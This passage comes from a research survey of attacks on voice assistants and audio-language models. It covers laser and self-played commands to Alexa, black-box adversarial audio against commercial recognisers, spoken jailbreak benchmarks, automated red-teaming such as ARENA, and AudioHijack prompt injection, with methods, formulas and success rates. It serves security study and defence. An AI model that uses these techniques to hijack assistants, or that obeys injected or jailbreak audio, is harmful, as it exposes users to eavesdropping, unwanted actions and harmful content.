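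The entry also notes that authorised users essentially never speak at these frequencies. A device could therefore treat strong sound above 16 kHz during a command as a warning sign. It would have to check before reducing the sampling rate, because audio at 16,000 samples a second, the rate Apple's wake-word detector uses, cannot represent such sound.

### Commands sent by light

Sugawara and colleagues found that microphones also respond to light. They varied a laser beam's intensity to match the waveform of a recorded command and aimed the beam at the microphone opening. The microphone's output followed the changes in light as if they were changes in air pressure.

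To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and illuminated its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage, because light striking a semiconductor produces a current. When they covered the chip with an opaque coating, that signal disappeared, but the membrane still responded to the laser, probably because the light made it vibrate. Some manufacturers already cover this chip with opaque resin, which, on this evidence, reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

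The researchers tested 17 devices using Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant or Facebook's Portal assistant. An attack counted as successful only if the device recognised each of the test commands, normally four, in three consecutive attempts. With a 5-milliwatt laser, the US limit for a consumer laser pointer, the attack worked on a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus at 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor available. With 60 milliwatts, it worked on most of the smart speakers at 50 metres, the limit of that test, but on two of the phones only up to 5 metres. In a more realistic test at 5 milliwatts, they controlled a Google Home on a windowsill from a tower 75 metres away, through closed double glazing.

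These distances require a clear line of sight and careful aiming. Success could also fall abruptly with distance. A Google Home Mini accepted 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres, 27 at 25 metres, and none at 27 metres. The owner might see the device light up or hear it reply, though an attacker could first tell it to lower its volume.

Every device had several microphones, but the laser hit only one. A voice in the room would normally reach all of them. A device could therefore refuse commands that only one microphone picks up, but none of the tested products did this.

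The study also found weaknesses in how the assistants authenticated users. Google and Alexa smart speakers blocked purchases by unfamiliar voices but let them unlock doors. The four phones and tablets checked the owner's voice only during the wake word, and the researchers found a synthetic voice that passed on each device. Alexa allowed three wrong PINs before requiring the phone app. Google Assistant left PIN checks to the makers of connected products, and one connected lock allowed unlimited guesses, so a program could try every four-digit code in about 36 hours. A limit on wrong guesses would fix that lock without changing the microphone or the recogniser.

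Sugawara and colleagues told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, the microphone supplier Analog Devices and the makers of the connected locks and cars about the attack before publishing it in November 2019.

### An Echo that obeyed itself

In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) played spoken commands through an Echo Dot's own loudspeaker, so they needed neither ultrasound nor a second loudspeaker. The Echo Dot's microphone picked up the commands, and the device woke and carried them out.

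An attacker who had briefly been alone with the device could connect to it by Bluetooth and play the audio. The victim could also open a malicious skill (an app for Alexa) that played the audio from an internet radio station the attacker controlled. The radio method could reach many devices at once, but the researchers ran their measurements over Bluetooth because such skills were available only in the United States.

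The Echo already had a partial defence. When it detects its wake word, it lowers the volume of whatever it is playing so that it can pick up the person's voice. This cut off the attacker's longer commands. But the researchers found a second flaw, which they called Full Volume, that stopped the Echo from lowering the volume of a Bluetooth stream. The table shows the flaw's effect on attacks using their best synthetic voice. Each score is the success rate over about 12 attempts, in tenths and rounded up, so 10 means more than 90%.

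| Command | In the open | Near a wall | Among other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the attacker's skill | 0 → 8 | 4 → 4 | 6 → 10 |
| "Call mom" | 2 → 10 | 8 → 8 | 8 → 9 |
| Dial a phone number | 0 → 6 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 10 |

Nearby objects helped by reflecting the sound back to the microphone. More than half of the 18 Echo owners in the researchers' survey kept theirs near such objects. The abstract's figure of 99% of commands executed correctly applies only to that placement. With two other synthetic voices, dialling a number rarely or never worked even with the Full Volume flaw.

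In tests of complete attacks using this flaw, the researchers switched off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, called a chosen number in 11 of 15 and changed a calendar in 8 of 9. They bought something on Amazon in all five attempts, although one purchase was the wrong item. Alexa asked for spoken confirmation of some commands, but the attacker's audio could include a "yes".

A third flaw let the attacker listen as well as give commands. A malicious skill could stay open and impersonate Alexa, passing the user's requests to the real service and reading out its answers. Amazon's rules limited silence in a skill's reply to ten seconds, but the device did not enforce the limit when a reply contained consecutive pauses, so the skill could wait silently for more than an hour.

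Esposito and colleagues tried all this in three households with their own device, without first telling the participants its exact purpose. The fake Alexa captured all 41 of the participants' requests. Everyone noticed the slow replies but attributed them to a bug, and only one person restarted the device. The commands were much harder to hide. Everyone in the same room and most people in the next room heard them, but nobody further away understood them. An attacker would therefore need to wait until the residents were out or asleep.

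The researchers also tried hidden commands made with *Devil's Whisper*, the attack on commercial devices mentioned earlier. At best, 16% of these sounds woke the Echo and 2% made it carry out the whole command. Even the successful ones worked only about 15% of the time when replayed. Plain synthetic speech was much more reliable, so a manufacturer that tested only sophisticated adversarial sounds might have concluded that self-issued commands were a minor problem.

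### What Amazon fixed

Esposito and colleagues reported the three flaws to Amazon in January 2021, and Amazon rated them medium severity. All three remained open in November 2021, when Amazon was working on fixes planned for December. The public register lists the attack as CVE-2022-25809 for third- and fourth-generation Echo Dots. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives it a critical score of 9.8 out of 10. The ratings may differ partly because they give different weight to the fact that people nearby can hear the command.

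It is unclear which fixes Amazon released. OECD's *Amazon Alexa Vulnerability Enables Self-Issued Malicious Commands* (2022) describes the flaw as patched, but its summary is labelled as AI-generated and doesn't distinguish between the three flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2022-25809* lists no solution or workaround from the vendor, but such entries are often incomplete, so this doesn't prove that Amazon left the flaws unfixed. A tester would have to check each flaw on a current device.

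The most direct fix is for the device to ignore its own output. It can run the wake-word detector on the audio it is playing and, when it finds a match, disregard the wake word that the microphone picks up at the same moment. Patents on detecting self-generated wake words go back to 2013. The device could also pause the audio when the wake word occurs. The Echo already did this for sound clips inside a skill's reply, so the researchers could use those clips only for very short commands. Pausing Bluetooth and radio too would probably stop most self-issued commands, but would interrupt music more often.

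Detecting whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker, as the Void system does, could help too. The assistant could ask the user to confirm sensitive actions on an unlocked phone, which an attacker who controls only the audio cannot do.

### Why retraining the recogniser may not help

Adversarial training helps when the recogniser's transcript is wrong. When an attacker sends "open the door" by ultrasound or laser, or plays it through the Echo's own speaker, the signal that reaches the recogniser contains those words, so the transcript is correct. Training the recogniser to output something else could make it miss genuine requests. Developers could train a model to detect traces of demodulation, but that model would be classifying the sound's source, and those traces vary with the hardware.

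Software has some influence on these attacks. Sugawara and colleagues needed six times as much laser power to control Facebook's assistant as to control Alexa on a Facebook Portal Mini, although both assistants used the same microphone. On an iPhone SE, DolphinAttack controlled Siri from 30 cm but Google's Chrome browser from only 16 cm. A stricter recogniser can therefore shorten an attack's range, but it may also reject owners who speak quietly or from across the room.

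Two papers from 2025 suggest that the underlying weakness remains. *SUAD* describes a new way to send commands through a table, and a defence that uses inaudible signals to block such attacks without affecting normal speech. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* uses the type of material that *MetaGuardian* proposes for defence to make an attack easier to carry and conceal. However, the distances and success rates above are a poor guide to how a current phone or speaker would respond, because they come from products released years ago and varied widely even between iPhones of the same period.

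## Tests of commercial recognisers and assistants from outside

An outsider can test Siri or Google's speech service only as a black box. Some researchers train their own imitation of the model, attack that, and hope the same sounds work on the real service. Others send the service thousands of slightly different sounds and keep the changes that improve the attack. A third option is to alter parts of the audio that matter to human listeners but that the recogniser's feature extraction mostly discards.

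All the attacks described here date from 2023 or earlier. Companies have changed their products since then, so these attacks may not work on current assistants.

### Imitating the target

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Devil's Whisper*, wanted to hide commands in songs so that commercial assistants would carry them out. (AudioHijack, whose first author is also called Chen, is by a different team.) They first tried the method from *CommanderSong*, which optimises against Kaldi. Google's speech service recognised only fragments of the resulting commands, such as "Hey Google".

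They then combined two models on their own computers. One was a large open-source Kaldi model with no connection to the target. The other was a small substitute, which they trained to imitate the target on just ten commands:

1. Synthesise the commands in 14 voices, vary their speed and add noise.
2. Send these clips to the company's cloud speech service and keep the ones it transcribes correctly, in most cases with a confidence score above 0.8. This takes about 1,500 queries.
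3. Train the small model on these clips and about seven hours of ordinary recorded speech.
4. Optimise a song against the large model, continue from the result against the small model, and alternate until the cloud service transcribes the command.
5. Play the sounds that fooled the cloud service to the assistant itself.

The varied clips help because services differ in which distortions they can handle. The clips that a service still recognises correctly therefore give the small model information about that service.

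The optimiser also used momentum, which carries over part of the previous step:

new direction = μ · previous direction + gradient / size of gradient

The number μ sets how much carries over from earlier steps. Changes that help at many successive steps add up and those that keep reversing cancel out, which makes the search steadier. Earlier work on images had found that this also helps adversarial inputs transfer to other models.

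To save queries, the program checked the cloud service's transcript only occasionally, and more often as the transcript improved. If it normally checked every 30 steps and the transcript already contained two words of the command, it divided 30 by 2 + 1 and checked every 10 steps. In one test on Amazon's service, the hidden command was "clear notification". The service first transcribed the audio as "I don't", then as "notification" after 10 to 30 steps on the small model, and as the full command after about 50.

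The table shows how many of ten commands worked in October 2019, with the large model alone and with both models.

| Target | Large model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Google cloud service, phone-call version | 10 | 10 |
| Google cloud service, command version | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft cloud service | 2 | 10 |
| IBM cloud service | 3 | 10 |
| Amazon cloud service | 1 | 4 |
| Google Assistant | 4 | 10 |
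| Google Home | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 |

In these figures, a command counted as a success on a device if the assistant carried it out at least twice in up to 30 plays. A sound that works only one time in ten would pass this test about 82% of the time. On Google Assistant, "call 911" worked in 19 of 30 plays, but "take a picture" worked in only 5 and "open YouTube" in 4. The "98%" in the paper's abstract is the share of commands for which the researchers found at least one usable sound, and an attacker who played a sound once would succeed much less often.

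The hidden commands were still much harder to understand than plain speech mixed into a song. In a listening test with 70 people, nobody recognised more than half the words of a hidden command on first hearing, though about two-thirds noticed noise. When the researchers mixed plain synthetic speech into the same songs, loudly enough to work about as often as the hidden commands, 43% of listeners recognised most of the command.

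Chen and colleagues seem to have needed both local models. When they used only a substitute model, trained with 5,100 queries, just one of four commands worked on Google's cloud service and none worked on a Google Home.

### Searching with transcripts alone

*Devil's Whisper* used the confidence scores that cloud services returned with their transcripts. A company could stop returning these scores, and the services of Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese speech company iFlytek already returned only the transcript. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Occam, an attack that needs only the transcript.

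A transcript gives the attacker almost no guidance when it is wrong. Occam therefore starts with a sound that already works, which is the command in plain synthetic speech, and gradually makes it more like the harmless recording x. It scores each candidate sound x′ as follows:

score = distance between x′ and x, if the service transcribes x′ as the command; otherwise infinity

The program looks for the lowest score. It first uses 15 queries to find roughly where, on the way from the synthetic speech to the harmless recording, the service stops hearing the command. Each query halves the remaining range, so 15 queries narrow it to 1/32,768 of the original. It then tries small moves:

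new sound = current sound + μ · (x − current sound) + random noise

The program keeps a move only if the service still recognises the command and the sound is closer to x. It multiplies the step size μ by 1.5 after a success and divides it by 1.5^(1/4), or about 1.11, after a failure. Four failures cancel one success, so μ settles where about one move in five succeeds. Because a clip can contain nearly 100,000 samples, Occam splits them into groups and works on one group at a time. It also varies the noise more in directions that have helped before.

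Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the cloud services of Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using about 30,000 queries per sound, which would take more than eight hours at one query a second. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. The program starts from synthetic speech and rejects any change that stops the service from recognising the command, so the attack can hardly fail if the service understands the original speech.

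The quietness of the perturbation is a better measure. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 14.4 dB, which means the perturbation had about 3.7% of the recording's power. Olivier and Raj's targeted attack, which had full access to the largest Whisper model, averaged 26.6 dB. The two studies attacked different recognisers, but the comparison suggests that an attacker without such access has to make the perturbation much louder.

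Siri has no public interface through which an outsider could send 30,000 files, so Zheng and colleagues built a second attack for assistants, NI-Occam, which makes no queries. They knew that adversarial audio transfers poorly between speech recognisers, so they used gradients from Kaldi to recreate key features of the spoken command inside a piece of music. They hoped that any recogniser trained on natural speech would respond to those features. In 2021, the sounds worked 52% of the time on average when played through the air to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and iFlytek. The signal-to-noise ratio was 9.65 dB, and volunteers recognised 6.4% of the sounds as commands after one hearing.

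### Changing how a sentence is spoken

*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) changes the prosody of a sentence, which includes its pitch, rhythm and loudness, instead of adding noise. A speech generator takes the original recording, its text and a list of prosody settings, and produces the same sentence spoken differently. The attacker searches for settings that make the recogniser transcribe the sentence as other words.

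The search begins with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best lists of settings, combines them and makes random changes. It can also lengthen or shorten a list, since longer sentences need more settings. Once the transcript is close to the target, the program estimates a gradient by trying K small random changes u₁ to u_K to the settings p:

estimated gradient = 1/(σK) · sum over k of loss(p + σ · u_k) · u_k

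Here σ sets the size of the changes. The sum weights each change by the loss it produces, so it shows roughly which way the loss rises or falls.

The loss should be lower for transcripts that sound closer to the target, but the number of letter edits is a poor measure of this. Turning "book" into "back" or "ok" takes two edits either way, although "back" sounds much more like "book". Yu and colleagues therefore also compared phonemes, and penalised swaps less if they often occur between accepted pronunciations of the same word. They added another term to favour natural-sounding speech.

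They took 500 recordings and tried to turn each into five other phrases. A success required an exact match.

| Recogniser | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7% | 1,386 |
| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3% | 1,275 |
| Google | 81.8% | 1,149 |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.2% | 1,067 |
| iFlytek | 90.6% | 908 |

Only the last three are commercial services. The two speaker-recognition systems in the study were open-source models with five enrolled speakers, and the attack fooled them 99.2% of the time. Those attacks used the systems' confidence scores, so they provide little evidence of how well a phone's speaker check would resist attack if it only accepts or rejects a voice.

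In a study with 168 participants, listeners got 4.7% of the words in the altered speech wrong, compared with 2.2% for the originals, and rated its quality only slightly lower. Someone near the device would hear an ordinary sentence while the recogniser transcribed a different one. But the two sentences usually have to sound alike, and the attack became less likely to succeed the more they differed. An attacker who wants a particular command may have to find a harmless sentence that sounds like it. The attack was also weaker when the audio was played through the air. When phones recorded the sounds and the researchers passed the recordings to the recognisers, the success rate fell from 57% at half a metre to 30% at two metres.

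### Altering what feature extraction throws away

In 2019, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues published what they called practical hidden voice attacks, which need neither a substitute model nor a long search. As Chen and colleagues describe them, the attacks distort speech while leaving the recogniser's features nearly unchanged. An attacker can reverse very short pieces of the sound, change its phase (the timing of each frequency's peaks), speed it up, or add high-frequency noise.

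Reversal works because the usual features record how strong each frequency is within a frame, but not when its peaks occur. For example, a Fourier transform of a four-sample frame, 4, 2, 0, 0, gives strengths of 6, 4.47 and 2 at the three frequencies that four samples can represent, and the reversed frame, 0, 0, 2, 4, gives the same strengths. In practice the match is approximate, because the reversed pieces do not line up with the recogniser's frames. High-frequency noise exploits an earlier step, in which the system filters out sounds beyond the range it needs for speech.

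These sounds are quick to make because the attacker only has to choose a few settings. Their weakness is that people hear a strange noise and may make out some of the words.

### The same attacks in 2023

Wang and colleagues tested several of these attacks again in their 2023 survey, along with the garbled commands that Carlini, Mishra and colleagues published in 2016. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

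| Attack | Google cloud | Azure cloud | Amazon cloud | Google Home | Echo | Siri | Bixby | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled commands | 9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed in 5-millisecond pieces | 9 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Played at double speed | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed and sped up | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random phase changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
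| Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Devil's Whisper* | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *SMACK*, built for Google | 8 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The cloud services were still easy to fool with several of these methods, but attacks on the assistants, which included Samsung's Bixby, mostly failed. *SMACK* succeeded eight times in ten on Google's cloud service, close to the 81.8% that Yu and colleagues reported. *Devil's Whisper* worked every time on the Google and Microsoft services but failed on every assistant, including the three it had fooled in 2019.

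Those failures are unlikely to be bad luck. If each sound still worked in a third of plays, ten sounds played once each would all fail on a given device only about 2% of the time. However, Wang and colleagues built new sounds, which may have been weaker than the originals. To check whether the music was drowning out the commands, they mixed plain spoken commands into it at the same signal power, and the assistants recognised all of them. Wang and colleagues suspect that processing on the device removes the hidden perturbation. The assistants may instead have stopped using the same models as the cloud services, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

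Some of the resistance comes from ignoring noisy speech, which blocks many adversarial sounds but may also force owners to repeat requests in a noisy kitchen. When Wang and colleagues played genuine wake phrases with white noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, Siri responded to 20% of them, Bixby to none and Google's assistant to 70%.

The wake phrase can also hide a weakness in how a device recognises the command that follows. None of the recognisers understood a garbled "Alexa" or "OK Google", although they handled longer garbled phrases such as "turn on airplane mode" well. A garbled command might therefore fail on a sleeping device but work after somebody has woken it normally. Wang and colleagues did find invented words that woke the assistants. "Ileqsar" woke the Echo every time, and "hey sirr e" woke Siri every time. A person might also mistake these for the real wake phrases,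 so they are closer to ordinary false activations than to hidden commands.

### Why sounds built for one recogniser fail on another

In image recognition, an outsider can often build a good substitute model with few queries. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on simple pictures of handwritten digits, in which 800 queries were enough for a transfer rate above 90% against commercial image services. Their own speech substitute reached a transfer rate of 25% after more than six times as many queries.

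Attacks on speech and speaker recognition also transferred poorly to other systems in the 2023 tests. Sounds from FakeBob, an attack on speaker recognition, fooled the two models they were built for ten times out of ten. They never fooled SpeechBrain, a newer open-source system, or the speaker checks of Google, Siri and Bixby. *SpecPatch*, which adds a short burst of sound to the user's own speech, also failed on every commercial system in the survey. Raina and colleagues similarly found that a segment that muted one size of Whisper usually had no effect on another.

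Several factors probably make it hard to transfer an audio attack from one recogniser to another. A targeted attack must produce a whole sequence of words, whereas an image attack needs only one label. Two recognisers can transcribe normal speech equally well and still draw the boundary between "open" and a similar sound in different places, so a recording altered just enough to fool one may not fool the other. Commercial models are also much larger than anything most attackers can train, and a small substitute may overfit to the few commands it has learned. A later language-processing step can also undo the attack. Wang and colleagues found that Bixby replaced implausible transcripts with more sensible words that sounded similar. Their tests don't measure how much each factor matters.

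The attacks that succeeded on commercial systems did not rely on transfer alone. Chen and colleagues trained a model on the target's answers and tested each candidate sound on the target's cloud service before playing it to a device. Occam and *SMACK* searched for adversarial audio by querying the target service directly. NI-Occam had no feedback from the target, but it put recognisable features of the spoken command into the sound. A sound that more closely resembles the real command should fool more recognisers, but a person is also more likely to understand it.

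Keeping a commercial recogniser's design secret gives some protection against sounds optimised on an unrelated model, but much less against a patient attacker with access to a matching cloud service. A manufacturer that wants to know how vulnerable its product is should test it with sounds built for its own recogniser, because published attack files will probably make the product look safer than it is.

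### How the choice of tests affects the results

Outside testers usually choose the commands, and that choice can raise the success rate. Chen and colleagues picked frequently used commands, and noted that assistants recognise some of these particularly well. They also began with 20 songs, dropped the noisier styles, and kept the five in which the command was hardest to hear. When they later tried the hundred songs on a Billboard chart, a cloud service recognised a given hidden command in 56 to 60 of them. The result from the five selected songs is relevant to an attacker who can choose the song, but the chart result is more useful to a company that wants to know how often its product fails.

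Demonstration pages are even more selective. The page for *EvilHarmony*, another attack on black-box speech recognisers, presents examples aimed at six commercial speech services. Other people can use these samples to check that an attack worked, but not to find out how many attempts failed.

Results can also go out of date before publication. In January 2019, Chen and colleagues got seven commands to work on Siri with sounds they had made for other companies' systems. By July, the sounds no longer worked. The researchers then tried eight ordinary mixtures of music and clear speech, and only one succeeded. They suspected Apple had changed Siri to ignore speech with music behind it. If so, the update may have stopped the attack without making the recogniser more robust, and the same command might still have worked if hidden in a different kind of sound.

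Readers often cannot tell which version of a system a study attacked. Chen and colleagues recorded the software version of the Google Assistant app, but found no detailed version numbers for the cloud services. Yu and colleagues assumed that the models would stay the same during the attack and that a company's cloud service would behave like its assistant.

Results from a company's cloud speech service often don't predict how its voice assistant will respond. In 2019, Amazon's cloud service transcribed only four of Chen and colleagues' ten hidden commands, while the Echo carried out all ten. The cloud service also mistranscribed some of the same commands in plain synthetic speech. In 2023, Google's cloud service accepted all ten *Devil's Whisper* sounds, but the Google Home accepted none. A cloud test can therefore overstate or understate the risk to the assistant. Measuring that risk requires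 playing the sounds to the device itself.

Differences in method make it hard to tell whether products have improved. Zheng and colleagues repeated *Devil's Whisper* in 2021 and reported success rates of about 50% across five cloud services. Three of those services returned no confidence scores, so the researchers left out the steps that used them. The lower rate may therefore reflect a weaker attack, different services or better recognisers. Small samples add to the uncertainty. An attack that works 25% of the time would still fail in all ten attempts in about one test in 18, so a zero in the 2023 table does not prove that an assistant was immune.

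A company's own testers can avoid most of these problems. They know which version is running and can record every failed attempt. They can also check whether the wake-word detector, the noise processing or the recogniser stopped a failed sound.

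## Red-team tests of assistants built on audio-language models

Testers of audio-language models have to assess the model's answer or action. An attack on a classic speech recogniser succeeds when the transcript is wrong, but an audio-language model can recognise every word correctly and still answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, or send an email that nobody asked for. A program can check whether the model called a particular tool with particular details. For long answers, researchers usually use another language model as the judge, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate.

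A user who tries a spoken jailbreak usually endangers other people, whereas auditory prompt injection targets the user. Injection is also harder, so a high jailbreak rate does not show that a stranger could take over someone's assistant.

### Spoken jailbreaks on ten open models

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of jailbreak on ten openly available models. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a collection written for text models, and converted them to speech with a synthesiser. The models received only the audio.

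Three of the attacks changed the words. One was a conventional text jailbreak read aloud, another put the request into a role-play, and another hid it among harmless tasks. In two further attacks, the researchers tried 20 versions of the sound and counted a success if any worked. For the first, a voice search, they varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, sex, speed and language. For the second, a signal search, they edited one recording, for example by changing its pitch or adding echo. They checked the clips with Whisper and replaced those it transcribed too poorly.

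| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per request | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (request read out plainly) | 7.1% | 3.3 | 47 |
| Text jailbreak read aloud | 17.6% | 10.7 | 61 |
| Role-play | 37.6% | 11.9 | 32 |
| Buried among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 11.2 | 68 |
| Voice search, 20 versions | 45.8% | 74.8 | 163 |
| Signal search, 20 versions | 22.3% | 58.5 | 262 |

The last column divides the time by the success rate to estimate the time per success. The estimate is rough because the times depend on the researchers' hardware, but it changes the ranking. The voice search found the most failures, so it is useful to a company that wants to know how badly its model can fail. Role-play produced a success in about a fifth of the time, so a real user is more likely to use it.

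An open safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, judged the answers. Feng and colleagues compared a sample of its labels with those of four graduate students, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the judge reached 0.86 on harmful answers and 0.81 on refusals of harmless requests. Even a good judge can inflate a best-of-20 rate, because one false alarm among 20 answers counts as a success. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of refusals, about 18% of the requests that a model had refused all 20 times would look like successes. Errors on that scale are unlikely here, because when the researchers added an instruction warning the models about harmful requests, the signal search succeeded on only 2.2% of the harmful requests, which leaves room for very few false alarms.

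The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Role-play | Voice search | Signal search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small (24B) | 86% | 66% | 40% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 45% | 24% | 1% | 25% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 5% | 55% | 62% | 6% |
| MOSS-Audio (4B) | 9% | 12% | 6% | 56% |

Audio Flamingo 3 would look fairly safe in a test that changed only the words. It complied with the plain request 22% of the time, and less often when the request was framed as role-play. MOSS-Audio's low rates are less impressive because it also refused more than half of the harmless requests.

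The same trade-off appeared when the researchers added defences. VoiceShield, a classifier that screens speech before it reaches the model, cut the success rate of text jailbreaks from 17.6% to 0.4% but barely affected the voice search, which still succeeded 44.1% of the time. The warning instruction cut the voice search's success rate to 9.8%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused from 17.1% to 46.1%. VoiceShield raised that share to 30.7%. These harmless requests can touch on sensitive subjects, such as drug use in fiction, so the models would probably refuse a smaller share of everyday requests. In a few cases, the warning instruction made attacks more successful. For Voxtral Small, the success rate of requests buried among harmless tasks rose from 39% to 50%.

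### Whether the sound adds risk of its own

A company that has already tested its language model with typed jailbreaks needs to know whether speech creates new failures. The clearest way to find out is to give one model the same words as text and as sound. Feng and colleagues used only sound, so their results don't directly show whether speech adds failures.

Their voice search is particularly hard to interpret because it also changed the language, and 1,717 of its 2,000 clips were not in English. A model that refuses less reliably in Korean may do so whether the user types or speaks.

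The signal search gives better evidence because it kept the same English words and the same synthetic voice. The models always chose the most probable next token, so playing an identical clip 20 times should have produced the same answer each time. The rise from 7.1% to 22.3% must therefore come almost entirely from changes to the sound, which shows that an edit that leaves the words intact can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Audio is not necessarily riskier than text, though, since an attacker who typed 20 slightly different versions of a request might gain just as much.

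Benchmarks now allow closer comparisons. *JALMBench* (2025) starts from 246 harmful queries and contains 11,316 text samples and 245,355 audio samples, with more than 1,000 hours of audio. Four of its eight attacks exist as both text and speech, and the other four were designed for audio. It supports 12 models and five defences, and includes variants in nine languages and three accents. A tester can therefore present the same words as text or speech, and vary the voice separately. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) pairs original clips with edited versions, and *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) adds a toolkit for altering clips without changing their meaning.

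Feng and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that speech adds some risk. It reports that Roh and colleagues (2025) found spoken jailbreaks more effective than text-only ones across several languages and accents, and that synthetic non-native accents worked better than native ones. In the *Jailbreak-AudioBench* tests, the SALMONN models were noticeably more vulnerable to jailbreaks in certain accents. In another study, moderately expressed emotion raised success rates. The effect evidently depends on the model, and a maker cannot assume that safety training on text will carry over to every voice. The same weakness could also be unfair to users if it makes a model behave differently towards people with different accents.

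### Automating the search

A fixed set of test clips can miss failures that a small change would have exposed. *ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes its own tests and revises them when they fail. The system looks for typed questions that are harmless on their own but get a harmful answer when combined with a sound. A filter that checks only the text would let these questions through.

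A language model called the controller runs the search:

1. The controller writes a question and either a line of speech or a description of a sound, such as an event in the street.
2. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, rejects the question if it is harmful by itself.
3. A synthesiser produces the audio. The target model first reports what it hears and then answers the question.
4. Another classifier, MD-Judge, scores the answer and identifies what went wrong. The target may have misheard the sound, refused, or merely described the clip.
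5. The controller revises the test, up to 30 times. Llama Guard 3 then judges the best attempt once.

A test case counts as a success only if the question is harmless by itself, the target recognises the sound, and the answer is harmful, usable and based on that sound. The researchers trained the controller on 2,000 test cases, first on those that scored well and then on pairs in which one case had scored higher than the other. They evaluated it on 520 different objectives from AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests.

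| Target | AJailBench | *JALMBench* | ARENA | Average attempts by ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.2% | 12.6% | 87.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.8% | 11.9% | 71.5% | 9.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 25.3% | 10.7% | 68.1% | 12.5 |
| GPT-Audio | 24.6% | 11.3% | 75.4% | 11.4 |

AJailBench is the benchmark from *Audio Jailbreak*. The comparison favours ARENA because it could keep revising its tests, while the two benchmarks used fixed ones. Without revision, ARENA succeeded only 23% to 30% of the time on the three open models. Most of the gains from revision came in the first ten rounds.

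*JALMBench* also scored low because only 25.3% of its questions passed the check that the text was harmless, a requirement it wasn't designed to meet. Dividing its scores in the table by this pass rate shows that the questions that passed succeeded 42% to 50% of the time. The low scores therefore don't mean that *JALMBench* is a weak test of spoken jailbreaks in general.

Using a separate judge for the final result was sensible, because a controller that had learned to exploit MD-Judge's errors would otherwise have received an inflated score. The separation was incomplete because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the questions during the search and checked them at the end, which makes their 96% to 100% pass rate unsurprising. The final judge also worked from text descriptions of the audio, and He and colleagues report no comparison with human ratings.

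Their results add some evidence that the sound itself matters. They kept the question and the description of the sound fixed, and had the synthesiser produce several clips from that description. The attack worked on MiMo-Audio 49% of the time with one clip, and 85% of the time when success with any of 16 clips counted. On Qwen2-Audio, the rate rose from 59% to 96%. Some of this gain may have come from chance, because the targets' responses were partly random and 16 attempts gave more opportunities for one to succeed. Playing one clip 16 times would have separated the two effects, but the paper reports no such test.

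Tests that ARENA found for one model worked on another 37% to 68% of the time, although it is unclear whether that is a share of all tests or only of those that succeeded on the original model. Either way, they transferred much better than most of the hidden commands described earlier. These tests depend on the combined meaning of the question and the sound, which any capable model will pick up, whereas a perturbation exploits the exact calculations of one recogniser. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore offers little protection against these tests.

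ARENA is cheap enough for a company to run before each release, and its failed attempts show why a test did not work. But its success rates measure how often a persistent, trained attacker can find at least one attack that works, not how often users would get harmful answers.

### Making the model give the attacker's instruction

AudioHijack, by Chen and colleagues at Zhejiang University and two universities in Singapore, is an auditory prompt injection attack in which the attacker controls the recording but not the user's question. The attacker also has the parameters of the target model or a closely related one.

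The simplest approach is to add a spoken command to the recording. Hou and colleagues examined injected audio in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025. Feng and colleagues class this work with attacks that state their instructions openly. Such a command works only on models that follow spoken instructions, and the user can hear it. Chen and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had tried to implant instructions with computed sounds. In that 2023 study, Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated the attack on two models, using perturbations that people could hear.

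AudioHijack optimises a sound to make the model begin its answer with words the attacker has chosen, such as a refusal, a web link or a tool call. The model then tends to treat those words as part of the user's request and act on them. As in the attacks on Whisper, the loss is low when the model gives each word of the target reply a high probability.

Models with discrete tokens pose the problem mentioned at the start, that rounding to the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues replaced the choice of one entry with weights over all of them when they computed the gradient:

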